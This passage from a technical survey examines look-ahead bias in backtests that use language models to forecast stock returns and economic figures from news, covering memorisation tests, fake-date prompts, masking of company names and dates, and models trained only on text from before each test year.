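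Memory can distort a backtest's profits even more than its accuracy, because newspapers write most about large price moves. Suppose the remembered tenth of stocks move by 6% and the others by 1%. The model that remembers them earns an average of 0.6% per trade in the backtest, and the skilled model earns 0.15%. On new headlines, only the skilled model still makes money.

### What Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu prove

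Lopez-Lira and colleagues turn this problem into a theorem. Let $\theta$ be the weights of a model trained on all available text, and $\theta_t$ the weights that the same training would have produced from text up to date $t$. For a question $Q_t$ asked as of that date, the researcher wants the answer on the left but gets the one on the right:

$$Y_t^{*} = \delta_{\theta_t}(Q_t), \qquad Y = \delta_{\theta}(Q_t, P)$$

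Here $\delta$ is the rule that picks the model's highest-scoring answer, and $P$ is any added instruction, such as "use only data before 2010". The theorem states that, whatever the instruction, $Y$ does not determine $Y_t^{*}$ or even rule out any possible answer. If today's model answers YES to the 2019 headline, a model trained only on data up to 2019 might have answered YES, NO or UNKNOWN.

Wrong forecasts are just as hard to interpret. The model may have failed to predict the outcome, or it may have memorised the outcome but imitated what forecasters believed at the time. A poor backtest therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks skill.

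The theorem is this strong because it assumes almost nothing about how training affects answers. Researchers can learn more if they assume more, for example that some events could not have been foreseen or that a model remembers some dates better than others. The tests below all depend on such assumptions.

### Tasks whose answers do not depend on the future

The problem disappears if $\delta_{\theta_t}(Q_t) = \delta_{\theta}(Q_t)$, meaning that later training text would not change the answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call such a task future-invariant. They sort common tasks roughly as follows:

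| Task | Future-invariant? | How later knowledge could matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting words, finding sentence boundaries | Likely | It shouldn't |
| Identifying the language or parts of speech | Likely | It shouldn't |
| Extracting names, dates and reported figures | Likely | The model may substitute a figure it remembers |
| Picking out the important passages | No | Importance became clear afterwards |
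| Judging tone or listing risks | No | Some worries came true |
| Finding similar documents | No | Two companies may have later met the same fate |
| Forecasting | No | The model may know the outcome |

Even extraction needs a spot check. If a model reads a 2019 press release reporting earnings of $1.20 a share and returns $0.80, the figure the company published a year later, it has used its memory instead of the text.

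The distinction suggests a safer way to backtest on old data. The model can do the mechanical work, such as recording the size of a dividend announced in a headline, while a separate rule fitted only to earlier returns makes the forecast. One such rule uses He's averages by type of news. But this method leaves out the model's own judgement of the news, which the headline test is meant to measure.

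### Covid-19 in forecasts from 2019

Sometimes a model's answer contains something nobody could have known on the date it is supposed to be forecasting from. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Llama 2 the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019. They asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020, using only information available by the date of the call. "COVID-19", a name that did not exist until February 2020, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Without the instruction about dates, it appeared in 12.2%.

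They also looked for subtler traces by repeating the exercise with calls from 2018 and risks for 2019. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of the answers for 2019, compared with 8.0% for 2020. Adding "supply chain" to the search raised the shares to 19.7% for 2019 and 26.6% for 2020. Answers that mentioned supply chains but not a pandemic or outbreak made up 17.5% and 18.6%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence that the model had information about the pandemic is strong, but there is little sign that this information changed how often it mentioned supply chains alone.

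Sarkar and Vafa ran a similar test on elections to the US House of Representatives. They gave Llama 2 biographies of the two leading candidates from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics. The model named the winner in 70% to 80% of very close races, which political scientists usually treat as unpredictable. Unless the biographies were saved before each election, some of this accuracy could have come from them rather than from the model's memory.

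As with recall probes, a negative result would not rule out that the model knows about later events. Both tests also need an event that is known to have been unpredictable. Stock returns don't meet this requirement, because whether they are predictable is the question being studied.

### Was the text in the training data?

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, treat a model's exposure to text in training as an omitted variable, a factor that affects the result but is missing from the analysis. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the headlines in its training data and 50% of other headlines. If 90% of the headlines in a researcher's archive were in the training data, the model's measured accuracy is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%. Its accuracy on tomorrow's headlines will be 50%, because none of them were in the training data.

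For each text $r$, they measure the leakage as

$$\frac{P(r \text{ in training} \mid r \text{ in the researcher's sample})}{P(r \text{ in training})} - 1$$

This is zero if the texts the researcher chose are as likely to be in the model's training data as other texts in the population the researcher wants to study. The measured accuracy then carries over to that population. It also carries over if the leakage is unrelated to the model's errors. A random sample of headlines from 2019 meets the first condition only for conclusions about 2019 headlines, so it cannot show how the model would do next year.

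To check for leakage, Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019 and asked for the rest. It completed 60 of them exactly. Some of these may be lucky guesses, because many financial headlines follow a template. Running the same test on headlines published after the model's training cutoff would show how many. But a model can also benefit from text it cannot reproduce word for word, so the real exposure could be much larger.

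They also asked GPT-4o to predict from short descriptions whether bills would pass the US House, and it was right 91.2% of the time. That accuracy isn't by itself evidence of skill or memory, because only 7.4% of the bills passed, and answering "fails" every time would have scored 92.6%.

Ludwig and colleagues suggest that confidential documents are safe to test on because they were never available for training. This holds only if the outcome was also confidential. An investment firm's private notes from 2019 may be absent from the training data, but that data could still include the share prices that followed. A test of stock forecasts should therefore check what the model has learned about the outcome.

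### Does accuracy rise with memory?

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, do this by comparing dates that a model remembers well with dates that it doesn't. If memory helps the forecasts, they should be more accurate on the dates it remembers. The June 2026 revision of the paper, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, sets out the procedure in five steps:

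1. Give the model a headline and ask whether it is good, neutral or bad for the share price. Score the answer +1, 0 or −1.
2. In a separate prompt, give only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the next trading day. Ask whether the share price went up or down that day, and allow "unknown" as an answer.
3. Read off the probability the model assigns to each of the three answers. The lookahead propensity is $L = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$. It is near 1 if the model commits to a direction and near 0 if it says it doesn't know.
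4. Check that $P(\text{up}) - P(\text{down})$ predicts the actual return. A model can commit to a direction and be wrong, so a high $L$ alone does not prove memory.
5. Test whether the headline score predicts returns better when $L$ is high, then repeat the test on dates after the cutoff.

The photography company Kodak is an extreme example. On 28 July 2020, it announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by about 318%. Given only Kodak's name, ticker and the date 29 July 2020, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". It also labelled the headline about the loan as good news. A model with no memory of the outcome could easily have given the headline the same label, so the label alone would not show that Llama had memorised the outcome.

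Gao and colleagues applied the procedure to 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023, within the training period of Llama 3.3. The recalled direction predicted returns on the half of the sample with higher $L$ but not on the other half, which is good evidence that the model remembered some outcomes. They then estimated

$$r_{i,t+1} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \varphi M_{i,t} + \eta L_{i,t+1} + \delta\,(M_{i,t} \times L_{i,t+1}) + u_{i,t+1}$$

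where $r$ is company $i$'s return on the next trading day, $M$ is the headline score and $u$ is noise. The terms $\alpha_i$ and $\lambda_t$ absorb each company's average return and each day's average return across companies. The interaction coefficient $\delta$ shows how much the score's effect grows as $L$ goes from 0 to 1.

| Lookahead propensity | Increase in next-day return per step in the score |
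| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.141 percentage points |
| 0.414 (the average) | 0.208 points |
| 1 | 0.303 points |

The estimate of $\delta$ is 0.162, with a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 3.64. Values above about 2 are conventionally significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A rise of one standard deviation in $L$ adds 0.067 points to the score's effect, about 32% of the 0.209 points measured without accounting for memory. The result hardly changes when the regression also controls for the model's confidence in its label.

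If the whole interaction came from memory, about two thirds of the score's average effect would remain at $L = 0$. This is only a rough estimate, because the proof behind the test covers whether memory affects the forecasts, not how much.

In a second application, the model was given the first 1,000 words of earnings calls and asked about the companies' future capital spending, such as on factories and equipment. Across 106,994 company-quarters from 2006 to 2020, a one-standard-deviation rise in $L$ increased the signal's effect by about 12%. This evidence is weaker because the t-statistic is 2.01 and $L$ was below 0.2 in 96% of cases, so the estimate depends on a small number of companies and quarters.

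### When the test can miss memory

The proof assumes that a forecast consists of the predictable part of the return plus a share $x$ of the surprise, which leaks in from memory. The slope linking actual returns to forecasts is then

$$\beta(x) = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2 + x\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + x^2\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\sigma_\mu^2$ is the variance of the predictable part and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ that of the surprise. With no memory, the slope is 1. If the predictable part accounts for 1% of the total variance, the slope rises to 5.5 when a tenth of the surprise leaks in, but falls back to 2.0 when half does. With perfect memory, the forecast equals the actual return and the slope is 1 again.

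A model with a very good memory could therefore show no positive interaction. The proof avoids this by assuming that the slope keeps rising with $L$, which researchers can check by estimating the slope separately for low, medium and high $L$. The problem is less serious for headline scores than for numerical forecasts, because a score of +1 cannot grow with the remembered return.

### Are the remembered events easier to predict?

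A positive interaction can also arise without memory. The average $L$ was 0.88 in 2020, far above any other year, and share prices moved unusually far that year. If good news adds more to the next day's return in a volatile market, the score will have a larger effect when $L$ is high. The term $\lambda_t$ removes the average return on each day, but not this difference in the score's effect. Heavily covered events may also have clearer consequences, which would make them easier to forecast without memory.

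On the other hand, the most heavily covered companies tend to be large, and Lopez-Lira and Tang found no drift after news about large companies. That should make the score less useful where $L$ is high.

The test on later data can't settle the question it was meant to answer. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* uses 7,568 headlines from 2024, after the model's cutoff, and finds no significant interaction (t-statistic 1.06). Besides the small sample, the problem is that $L$ was almost exactly zero for every headline, so there were no high values to compare with low ones. The estimate of $\delta$ is about 10,000, with a standard error of about 9,600, which is compatible with both zero and the earlier 0.162. With a hundred times as many headlines, the standard error would still be nearly 1,000.

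The sharp fall in $L$ supports the claim that it measures memory, though the fall began well before the stated cutoff of December 2023. Gao and colleagues report that the average $L$ fell from 0.88 in 2020 to 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022 and 0.016 in 2023.

Surprisingly, the score's effect on its own was 0.436 points per step in 2024, about twice the 0.209 points from the earlier period. Memory cannot explain the higher figure. Returns may have been easier to predict from these headlines in 2024, which is why Sarkar and Vafa warn against relying too heavily on comparisons of results before and after a cutoff. The 2024 result is evidence of a real signal, although it comes from a single year and does not include trading costs.

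A better control would run the same regression on the same headlines with a signal that contains no memorised outcomes, such as a count of positive and negative words. If the word count's effect also rises with $L$, the memorised events are easier to predict. If only the language model's effect rises, memory is the more likely explanation.

### A test on 27 years of front pages

The same reasoning applies to published studies. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and DeepSeek*, collected 84,535 front-page headlines and alerts from the *Wall Street Journal*, dated 1996 to 2022. They asked GPT-3.5 whether each suggested that US stock prices were going up or down, then calculated each month's share of good news. A rise of one standard deviation in this share was associated with a 0.53% higher market return the following month, while the share of bad news did not predict returns.

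GPT-3.5's training data run to September 2021, so 309 of the 324 months fall within its training period. The study also reports an out-of-sample test from 2006 to 2022, in which a portfolio using the forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, against 0.30 for the market. But only the regression that turns the monthly share into a forecast was out-of-sample. The language model that labelled the headlines had already been trained on text from most of the period. Monthly returns on the whole market are also among the outcomes that models recall best.

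Chen and colleagues offer several arguments against look-ahead bias:

- **GPT-3.5 learned language, which changes little over time, and nobody trained it on returns.** This doesn't answer the concern, because ordinary news text reports what markets did.
- **GPT-4 has later training data but did no better.** Both models had seen text from nearly the whole period, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of memory.
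- **GPT-3.5's advantage over BERT did not jump after 2018.** BERT is a much smaller Google model released in 2018. Chen and colleagues argue that the two had the same information about earlier years, but a model with far more weights and training text can remember far more of it.
- **The forecasts still worked from October 2021 to December 2023.** This is the right kind of evidence. But it uses weekly instead of monthly returns, and only about 80 weeks remain after the first 35, which they used to fit the regression. If the signal explained 1% of the variation in returns, a sample of that size would typically give a t-statistic of only about 0.9.

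The comparison with BERT has another problem. Chen and colleagues plot GPT-3.5's cumulative advantage in forecast error, which rises sharply during the 2008 financial crisis and is then flat. A flat line on a cumulative plot means that the two models' forecasts were about equally accurate, but Chen and colleagues read it as sustained outperformance. GPT-3.5 gained its lead during the crisis, which its training text must have covered extensively.

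Some results do not fit a simple memory explanation. If a model were using hindsight about 2008, we might expect its labels for bad news to predict returns, as well as its labels for good news. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, could also have learned the outcomes, yet its labels did not predict returns. The signal may therefore be real, but nearly all the evidence comes from months in which the study cannot separate it from memory.

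### Changing only the date

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, test for memory by changing only the dates in a prompt. One of their prompts sets the date as 15 May 2005, gives current US growth, inflation and interest rates, and asks for the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year later. Apart from those figures, the model may not use any knowledge from after May 2002. A second version keeps the figures and the restriction but moves the current date and the forecast date far into the future. If the model uses only what it is allowed to, its forecasts should be similar in both versions.

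A further test moves the restriction to the real forecast date. It can also detect whether the model relies on background knowledge of the period, such as policy debates, that it would not have when forecasting the real future. None of the models examined passed either test.

The Chinese model Kimi K2 answered the 2005 prompt with a forecast of 5.0%, exactly the rate the Federal Reserve had set by May 2006. Its explanation cited the growth and inflation figures in the prompt, the pace of rate rises in the 1990s and pre-2002 estimates of a neutral interest rate. That reasoning is sensible and could have produced the forecast, but the model could also have recalled the actual rate from its training data.

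A model can fail a fake-date test for reasons other than look-ahead bias, for example if it predicts different interest rates in the distant future. Eliseev and Seleznev also point out that passing would not prove that a model is unbiased. Still, the test is easy to run and needs only the model's answers, whereas the lookahead propensity requires token probabilities or many repeated answers to estimate them.

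## Telling the model to ignore the future, and hiding names and dates

A fake-date test can show that a backtest may be contaminated, but it doesn't remove the contamination. The two easiest remedies change only the prompt. A researcher can tell the model to use no information from after a certain date, or can remove names and dates that might help it recall what happened.

### Imposing a knowledge limit

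Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no knowledge from after December 2010, then asked it for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They counted an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 2.5% as the actual figure, a threshold that splits the quarters about evenly. They put the instruction in the system message (standing instructions that apply to the whole conversation), in the user's message with the question, or in both.

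| Where the limit appeared | Accuracy to 2010 | Accuracy from 2011 | Refusals from 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System message only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 1 of 51 |
| User's message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 32 of 50 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 38 of 51 |

When GPT-4o was instructed only in the system message to ignore information after 2010, it was as accurate after that year as before. Its average error for the later quarters was 0.05 percentage points, and nobody in 2010 could have forecast the next 12 years of growth that precisely. After the model's real cutoff in October 2023, its accuracy was 40%, though only six quarters were available.

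Putting the limit next to the question seems to work better, but the model then refused to answer for most of the later quarters. With the limit in both messages, a backtest would keep 13 of its 51 forecasts. The instruction also did little in a test on the S&P 500's daily close, where the user's message told GPT-4o to use nothing from after the previous day. The model's average error for dates before its real cutoff rose from 0.61% to 0.81%, still far below the 17.2% error for dates after it.

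### Why lower accuracy would not prove forgetting

Telling a model to ignore later figures doesn't remove them from its weights. The 13 answers that GPT-4o gave with the limit in both messages were too high by 0.58 percentage points on average, and almost all the errors were in that direction. A forecaster in 2010 who expected growth to return to its old pace could have made similar errors. The answers alone can't show whether GPT-4o reasoned that way from older data or knew the true figures and imitated such a forecaster, and the same is true of any wrong forecast from before the cutoff.

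Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the same problem affects fine-tuning (further training) meant to make a model "forget" later events. The answers alone don't show whether the training removed the information or only stopped the model from revealing it. Likewise, when Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 a past date as the current one, the model's stated knowledge of outcomes changed, but its accuracy hardly did.

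Adding an instruction costs nothing, but a good backtest result deserves no more trust because the prompt contained one.

### From a masked name to entity neutering

Masking removes identifying details from the text. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, wrote a program that looks for a company's name, its abbreviation and up to 20 of its products, and replaces each with "Blahblahblah". In "Walgreens 4Q Profit Falls as Overseas Unit Struggles Amid Pandemic", it replaced "Walgreens" but left "Pandemic", which still shows roughly when the headline appeared. In a headline about Microsoft, it replaced both "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left the name of the video game "Halo Infinite", which is enough to identify the company.

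Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic proposed a more thorough method called entity neutering. In the version used by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, it works as follows:

1. A language model replaces identifying details with placeholders.
2. An independent model tries to work out the company and the date. If it gets neither, the text is ready.
3. Otherwise, the first model also paraphrases the text to remove recognisable phrasing, and the independent model tries again.
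4. If it still succeeds, a new round begins with more aggressive masking. After three rounds, the procedure keeps the last version, even if it fails the check.

*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) suggests replacing names and other details with similar ones from other texts rather than with placeholders. This keeps the text natural, but a model might then apply what it knows about the wrong company.

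### Can the model still recognise the company?

Mullins and his co-authors removed identifying details from more than 500,000 news articles and found that language models then identified the company no more often than chance. When the models could not identify the company, the original and edited articles received the same sentiment more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well.

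Longer texts are harder to disguise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed identifying details from chief executives' opening statements on earnings calls between 2006 and 2023, then asked GPT-4o to identify them.

| Masked calls | Company correct | Quarter and year correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | 100% | 93% |
| Meta | 100% | 2% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 1% |
| Large companies | 66% | 8% |
| Medium-sized companies | 41% | 7% |
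| Small companies | 31% | 6% |

GPT-4o even recognised a call by Ethan Allen, a furniture company far less famous than Apple, and correctly dated it to the first quarter of 2018. The masked text had no names, numbers, places or dates, but it still mentioned wholesale and retail backlogs, design centres, a large order delayed at the customer's request and a recent change in the tax laws.

Wu and colleagues got much lower rates for earnings calls, probably in part because they used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to guess the company. It named the company in 67% of calls after a standard tagging program had replaced the names, numbers, dates and places, but in only 9% after neutering. Neutering stops once the checking model fails to identify the company, and a larger model may still succeed, so the check should use the model that will make the forecasts, or a stronger one.

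Single headlines are much easier to mask. GPT-4o identified the company from one masked headline 7.5% of the time for the largest tenth of companies and 0.6% of the time for the smallest tenth. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that the 7.5% rate is five times that of random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time. When GPT-4o saw at least ten masked headlines about one company from the same month, it identified the company 21% of the time overall and 56% for the largest tenth.

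A model can recognise a company without remembering its returns. GPT-4o's success rate was 29% on the monthly groups from after its cutoff, slightly higher than on earlier ones, although it could not have known what happened next. The commercial models that Dehkordi and colleagues tested also picked the right company from four candidates for 62% to 74% of masked news items, compared with 28% for guessing from how much news each company had. But recognising a company can help a model recall any outcomes it has memorised, so masking that leaves the company recognisable can't rule out memory.

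Hiding dates is also difficult, as GPT-4o's dating of front-page headlines suggested. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, estimated the University of Michigan consumer sentiment index to within 2.2 points on average from the same month's undated prices, policy settings and headlines. If the model was forecasting from memory, its forecasts should have had the same errors as its recall, but the study found no significant relation between the two sets of errors. Researchers could run the same check on share prices that a model recalls well but imperfectly.

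### The distraction effect

Glasserman and Lin ran GPT-3.5 on headlines with company names left in and with them masked, and found that masking raised the backtest's return. Masking should lower the return if the names help the model recall outcomes. They tested headlines from the web about companies of all sizes and Thomson Reuters headlines about S&P 500 companies. The table gives average daily long-short returns before costs.

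| Headlines | Named | Masked | p-value of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web, January 2015 to September 2021 (in training) | 25.1 bp | 31.0 bp | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, same period | 10.7 bp | 13.8 bp | 0.017 |
| Web, October 2021 to December 2022 (after training) | 16.3 bp | 11.1 bp | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, same period | 6.1 bp | 12.2 bp | 0.064 |

They attribute the better results for masked headlines to a distraction effect, in which a model's general knowledge about a company interferes with how it interprets the text. Their example is the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow", which is neither good nor bad news. A model might rate it as bad because it has memorised the poor results that followed, which would be look-ahead bias. It might instead rate it as good only because its training data showed that Google generally did well in 2019, which would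 be distraction.

GPT-3.5 said a headline about Pfizer's $160 billion offer for Allergan was bad for Allergan's shares, citing debt and integration problems. With the names hidden, it said the same headline was good. The shares rose 6%. The deal collapsed about six months later and the shares fell 15%. Knowledge of that collapse may have influenced GPT-3.5's first answer, even though it was irrelevant to a one-day trade.

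Glasserman and Lin also blame overconfidence. Among the web headlines from the training period, when the named version got a wrong label and the masked version got UNKNOWN, the trade lost 242 bp on average, compared with 97 bp in the reverse case. Overconfidence can't fully explain the result, because the reverse case was about 12 times as common.

The evidence for distraction is strongest for large companies, which appear most often in training text. After the cutoff, masking still seemed to help with the Thomson Reuters headlines, but the web headlines did better with names left in. Neither difference is statistically significant at conventional levels. All these results come from one old model, so they are a weak reason to mask headlines in live trading.

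### What masking removes

Masking can also remove information needed to interpret the news. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. At a struggling retailer, the layoffs may signal deeper trouble, while at a profitable technology company they may show that managers are controlling costs. After masking, both announcements can become "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees".

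To measure the loss without interference from memory, they used 2,488 earnings calls from after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff. The model read each call and estimated the probability that S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within a year. The table shows how much the actual probability of a downgrade rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in the model's estimate.

| Text given to the model | Increase in downgrade probability |
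| --- | --- |
| Original | 6.1 percentage points |
| Neutered | 4.9 points |
| Tagged, with all categories replaced | 4.7 points |
| Tagged, but with numbers and dates kept | 5.8 points |
| Tagged, but with people and organisations kept | 5.8 points |

When the researchers put the original and masked estimates into the same regression, the masked estimates added nothing detectable. Leaving the numbers unmasked recovered most of the loss, which suggests keeping them where they don't identify the company.

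Wu and colleagues also asked the model to assess ten credit-risk factors and quote a passage for each. About 41% of the lost predictive power came from passages that the model dropped or replaced. The rest came from passages that it still cited but interpreted differently, usually more pessimistically.

The original text also predicted stock returns better than the masked text did, for both earnings calls and headlines. But the returns for calls were measured around the announcement, so they include the initial reaction. The call results therefore don't show how much masking would cost someone who can trade only on the drift that follows.

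This seems to contradict Glasserman and Lin's finding that masked headlines did better, but the two studies used different models and different masking. Glasserman and Lin removed only the company's name and products and left the numbers in place.

### Interpreting the gap between named and blind runs

Researchers often run the same backtest once with names and once without, and treat the difference as a measure of memory. But the difference combines several effects:

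$$R_{\text{named}} - R_{\text{blind}} = (M - M') + I - D$$

Here $M$ is the return that memory adds in the named run, and $M'$ is the return it still adds after masking. $I$ is the return from the information that masking removes, and $D$ is the return lost to the distraction that masking prevents. Suppose memory adds 20 bp in the named run and 5 bp in the blind run, the removed information adds 3 bp, and distraction takes away 18 bp. The gap is then zero, and a researcher could easily conclude that memory had played no part.

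Mullins and his co-authors interpret the gap as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. That holds only if the lost information is worth at least as much as the surviving memory and the distraction together ($I \geq M' + D$). Wu and colleagues found a gap even after the cutoff, so a gap can appear when there is no memory.

Similar results with and without names are therefore only mildly reassuring. In *Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026), for example, masking the names of eight banks changed estimates of risk to the financial system by 12% to 14% but did not change the main conclusion. The model could still have recognised the banks, or the crisis, from the rest of the news.

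When both versions are run on data from after the cutoff, $M$ and $M'$ are zero and the gap is only $I - D$. Subtracting this from the gap inside the training period should leave the effect of memory. For Glasserman and Lin's data, the result is about −11 bp for the web headlines and +3 bp for Thomson Reuters, so there is no consistent sign of a gain from memory. The subtraction also assumes that lost information and distraction are the same in both periods. The Allergan case suggests that distraction differs, because later events can distract a model only if it has learned about them.

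A third run that gives the model only the company's name can reveal more. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) found that the name alone produced nearly the same score as the full transcript. In a stock backtest, a similar result would mean that the news contributed little.

### When to use masking

Masking is most useful for short, routine headlines about smaller companies. The GPT-4 headline test also found most of its drift in this kind of news. A masked report that a director has sold shares looks much like thousands of others. If the strategy still makes money when the model can't identify the companies, the model is unlikely to be recalling particular outcomes, though it could still be applying patterns that became apparent only later.

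Masking gives much weaker protection for earnings calls, very large companies and forecasts of the whole market, where it works better as a check on the main result. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), for instance, scores analysts' reports with nothing masked, only the company masked, only the target price masked, and both masked. Jeon's *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* applies masking to trading agents.

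A researcher who relies on masking should report how often the forecasting model could still identify the company and the date, and how much masking reduced accuracy on text from after the training cutoff. Discarding the texts that the model identified doesn't rule out look-ahead bias in the rest, because the model may still draw on memory through clues that the identification test missed.

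## Models trained only on text from before the test date

Masking removes clues that might trigger a model's memory, but the memory stays in the weights. Developers train a time-limited model only on text published before a chosen date. If that text ends in December 2018, the model cannot recall how a stock moved after a 2019 headline. No instruction can reliably make a current model answer as a model trained only up to that date would.

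### Building a model for each year

Training text that ends in 2018 lacks many of the companies and phrases in the news of 2023, so researchers usually build one model per year. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) started with 7 billion tokens of web pages, news and scientific papers from before 2000. Because that is very little text, they selected it for quality and trained on it several times. For each later year, they continued training the previous year's model on newer text. The two resulting families are ChronoBERT, which is better suited to producing embeddings, and ChronoGPT, which generates text.

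Two newer model families use FineWeb, a public collection of web pages that begins in 2013. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) trained a model called PIT-4B on FineWeb in date order and saved a copy at the end of each year. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained 12 separate models from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version.

| Family | Weights | Training text | Yearly models |
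| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChronoBERT | 149 million | 460 billion tokens for the 1999 model, counting repeats | 1999 to 2024 |
| ChronoGPT | 124 million, later about 1.5 billion | 21 billion tokens for the first 1999 model, 70 billion for the larger one, counting repeats | 1999 to 2024 |
| PIT-4B | 4.2 billion | 1 trillion tokens by 2024 | 2013 to 2024 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion tokens for each model | 2013 to 2024 |

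Training each year's model from scratch makes it easier to compare models from different years. The DatedGPT models, which are trained this way, all had about the same amount of training text. The 2024 copy of PIT-4B was trained on far more text than the 2013 copy, so it may do better simply because of the extra training.

A researcher can also use one old model for a whole test. One study, for example, applies ChronoGPT's 1999 model to news from 2004 onwards. Changes in performance over time then can't come from switching models, though the model's knowledge gets steadily more out of date.

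### Wrongly dated text

Later information can still get into a time-limited model if its training text is misdated. Yan and colleagues date each web page by when a crawler, a program that copies web pages, saved it. A page saved in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but this is harmless because everything on the page existed by 2015. Publication dates are riskier because a page dated 2012 may include text added years later.

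Later information can also enter a model with an earlier cutoff when software for digitising print assigns the wrong date to an article, as He, Lv and colleagues (2025) warn in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*.

To check for training text from after its cutoff, each yearly model was asked to complete sentences about US presidents and major events. One sentence was about the global economy in 2020, and the correct completion was Covid. The models correctly completed 76 of 80 sentences about events before their cutoff and none of 76 about events after it. This rules out a large leak, but a few hundred misdated earnings reports would probably not change how a model completes sentences about presidents and major events.

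Yan and colleagues measured perplexity on company headlines from each quarter, which are closer to the text a stock test uses. Perplexity is high when a model gives low probabilities to the words that actually come next. For the 2020 model, it began to rise steadily around the end of the training data, as expected if the model had not seen later headlines.

### Teaching a model to answer without teaching it the future

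A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but often doesn't answer a question. Instruction tuning, which trains the model further on example requests and answers, fixes this. But most of the available examples were written by people or language models with knowledge from after the test date, so tuning on them can reintroduce the information that developers kept out of pretraining.

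For ChronoGPT-Instruct, He and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to screen the examples and kept only the 425,000 or so that it classified, with full confidence, as needing no knowledge from after 1999. All the yearly models share this set, which guards against look-ahead bias but may skew the later models towards the language of the 1990s.

Kelly and colleagues used a looser filter. They asked GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, whether an example contained facts that could become outdated. Their prompt gives "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as an example to keep, because this fact about a programming tool will not change. But React 18 came out in 2022, so a model meant to stop in 2013 could learn about it. A fact about programming is unlikely to affect a stock forecast, but the filter tests for the wrong thing, because a fact that never changes can still date from after the cutoff.

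Yan and colleagues built a separate set of about 60,000 examples for each year. A current language model turned that year's web pages into questions and answers, using only content from the page and a fixed list of connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions. A script rejected any example that used anything else. This keeps later facts out of the wording, although models trained on later text still chose the pages and the questions.

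### Do time-limited models predict returns?

Songrun He and colleagues first tested their models' embeddings of headlines, rather than their answers to prompts. They forecast each stock's next-day return from the embeddings of its headlines, using a ridge regression fitted only to earlier months. In a backtest from January 2008 to July 2023, they bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest. The results exclude trading costs.

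| Model | Weights | Training text ends | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | December 2023 | 4.90 |
| ChronoBERT | 149 million | Year before each forecast | 4.80 |
| ChronoGPT | 124 million | Year before each forecast | 4.48 |
| BERT | 110 million | October 2018 | 4.18 |
| FinBERT | 110 million | December 2019 | 3.86 |
| StoriesLM | 110 million | December 1963 | 3.42 |

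ChronoBERT's ratio is statistically indistinguishable from Llama's, though ChronoGPT's is significantly lower. He and colleagues conclude that look-ahead bias is modest in this task.

The last row may be the best evidence in the table. StoriesLM was trained on newspapers that stop in 1963, so it cannot have memorised anything about the test period, yet its portfolio still had a Sharpe ratio of 3.42. The regression applied to its output was fitted to more recent returns, which makes up for what the old model lacks. Because a regression can compensate for a model's poor interpretation of the news, similar Sharpe ratios do not mean that two models interpret the news equally well.

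Kelly and colleagues ran a monthly version from 2014 to May 2020. Portfolios based on PIT-4B had Sharpe ratios of roughly 1.0 to 1.5, compared with about 0.7 for the basic ChronoGPT. Using the final copy of PIT-4B for the whole period made little difference, even though that copy had been trained on later text. But with just over six years of data, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.4, so the test could easily miss a moderate look-ahead effect.

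They also say that avoiding look-ahead bias reduces general ability very little, but their figures only partly support this. PIT-4B averaged 58.1% on seven standard language tests. Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of about the same size whose training text was not restricted by date, averaged 69.2%, and a Gemma-3 model with a quarter as many weights averaged 58.5%.

### What does "54% to 62%" mean?

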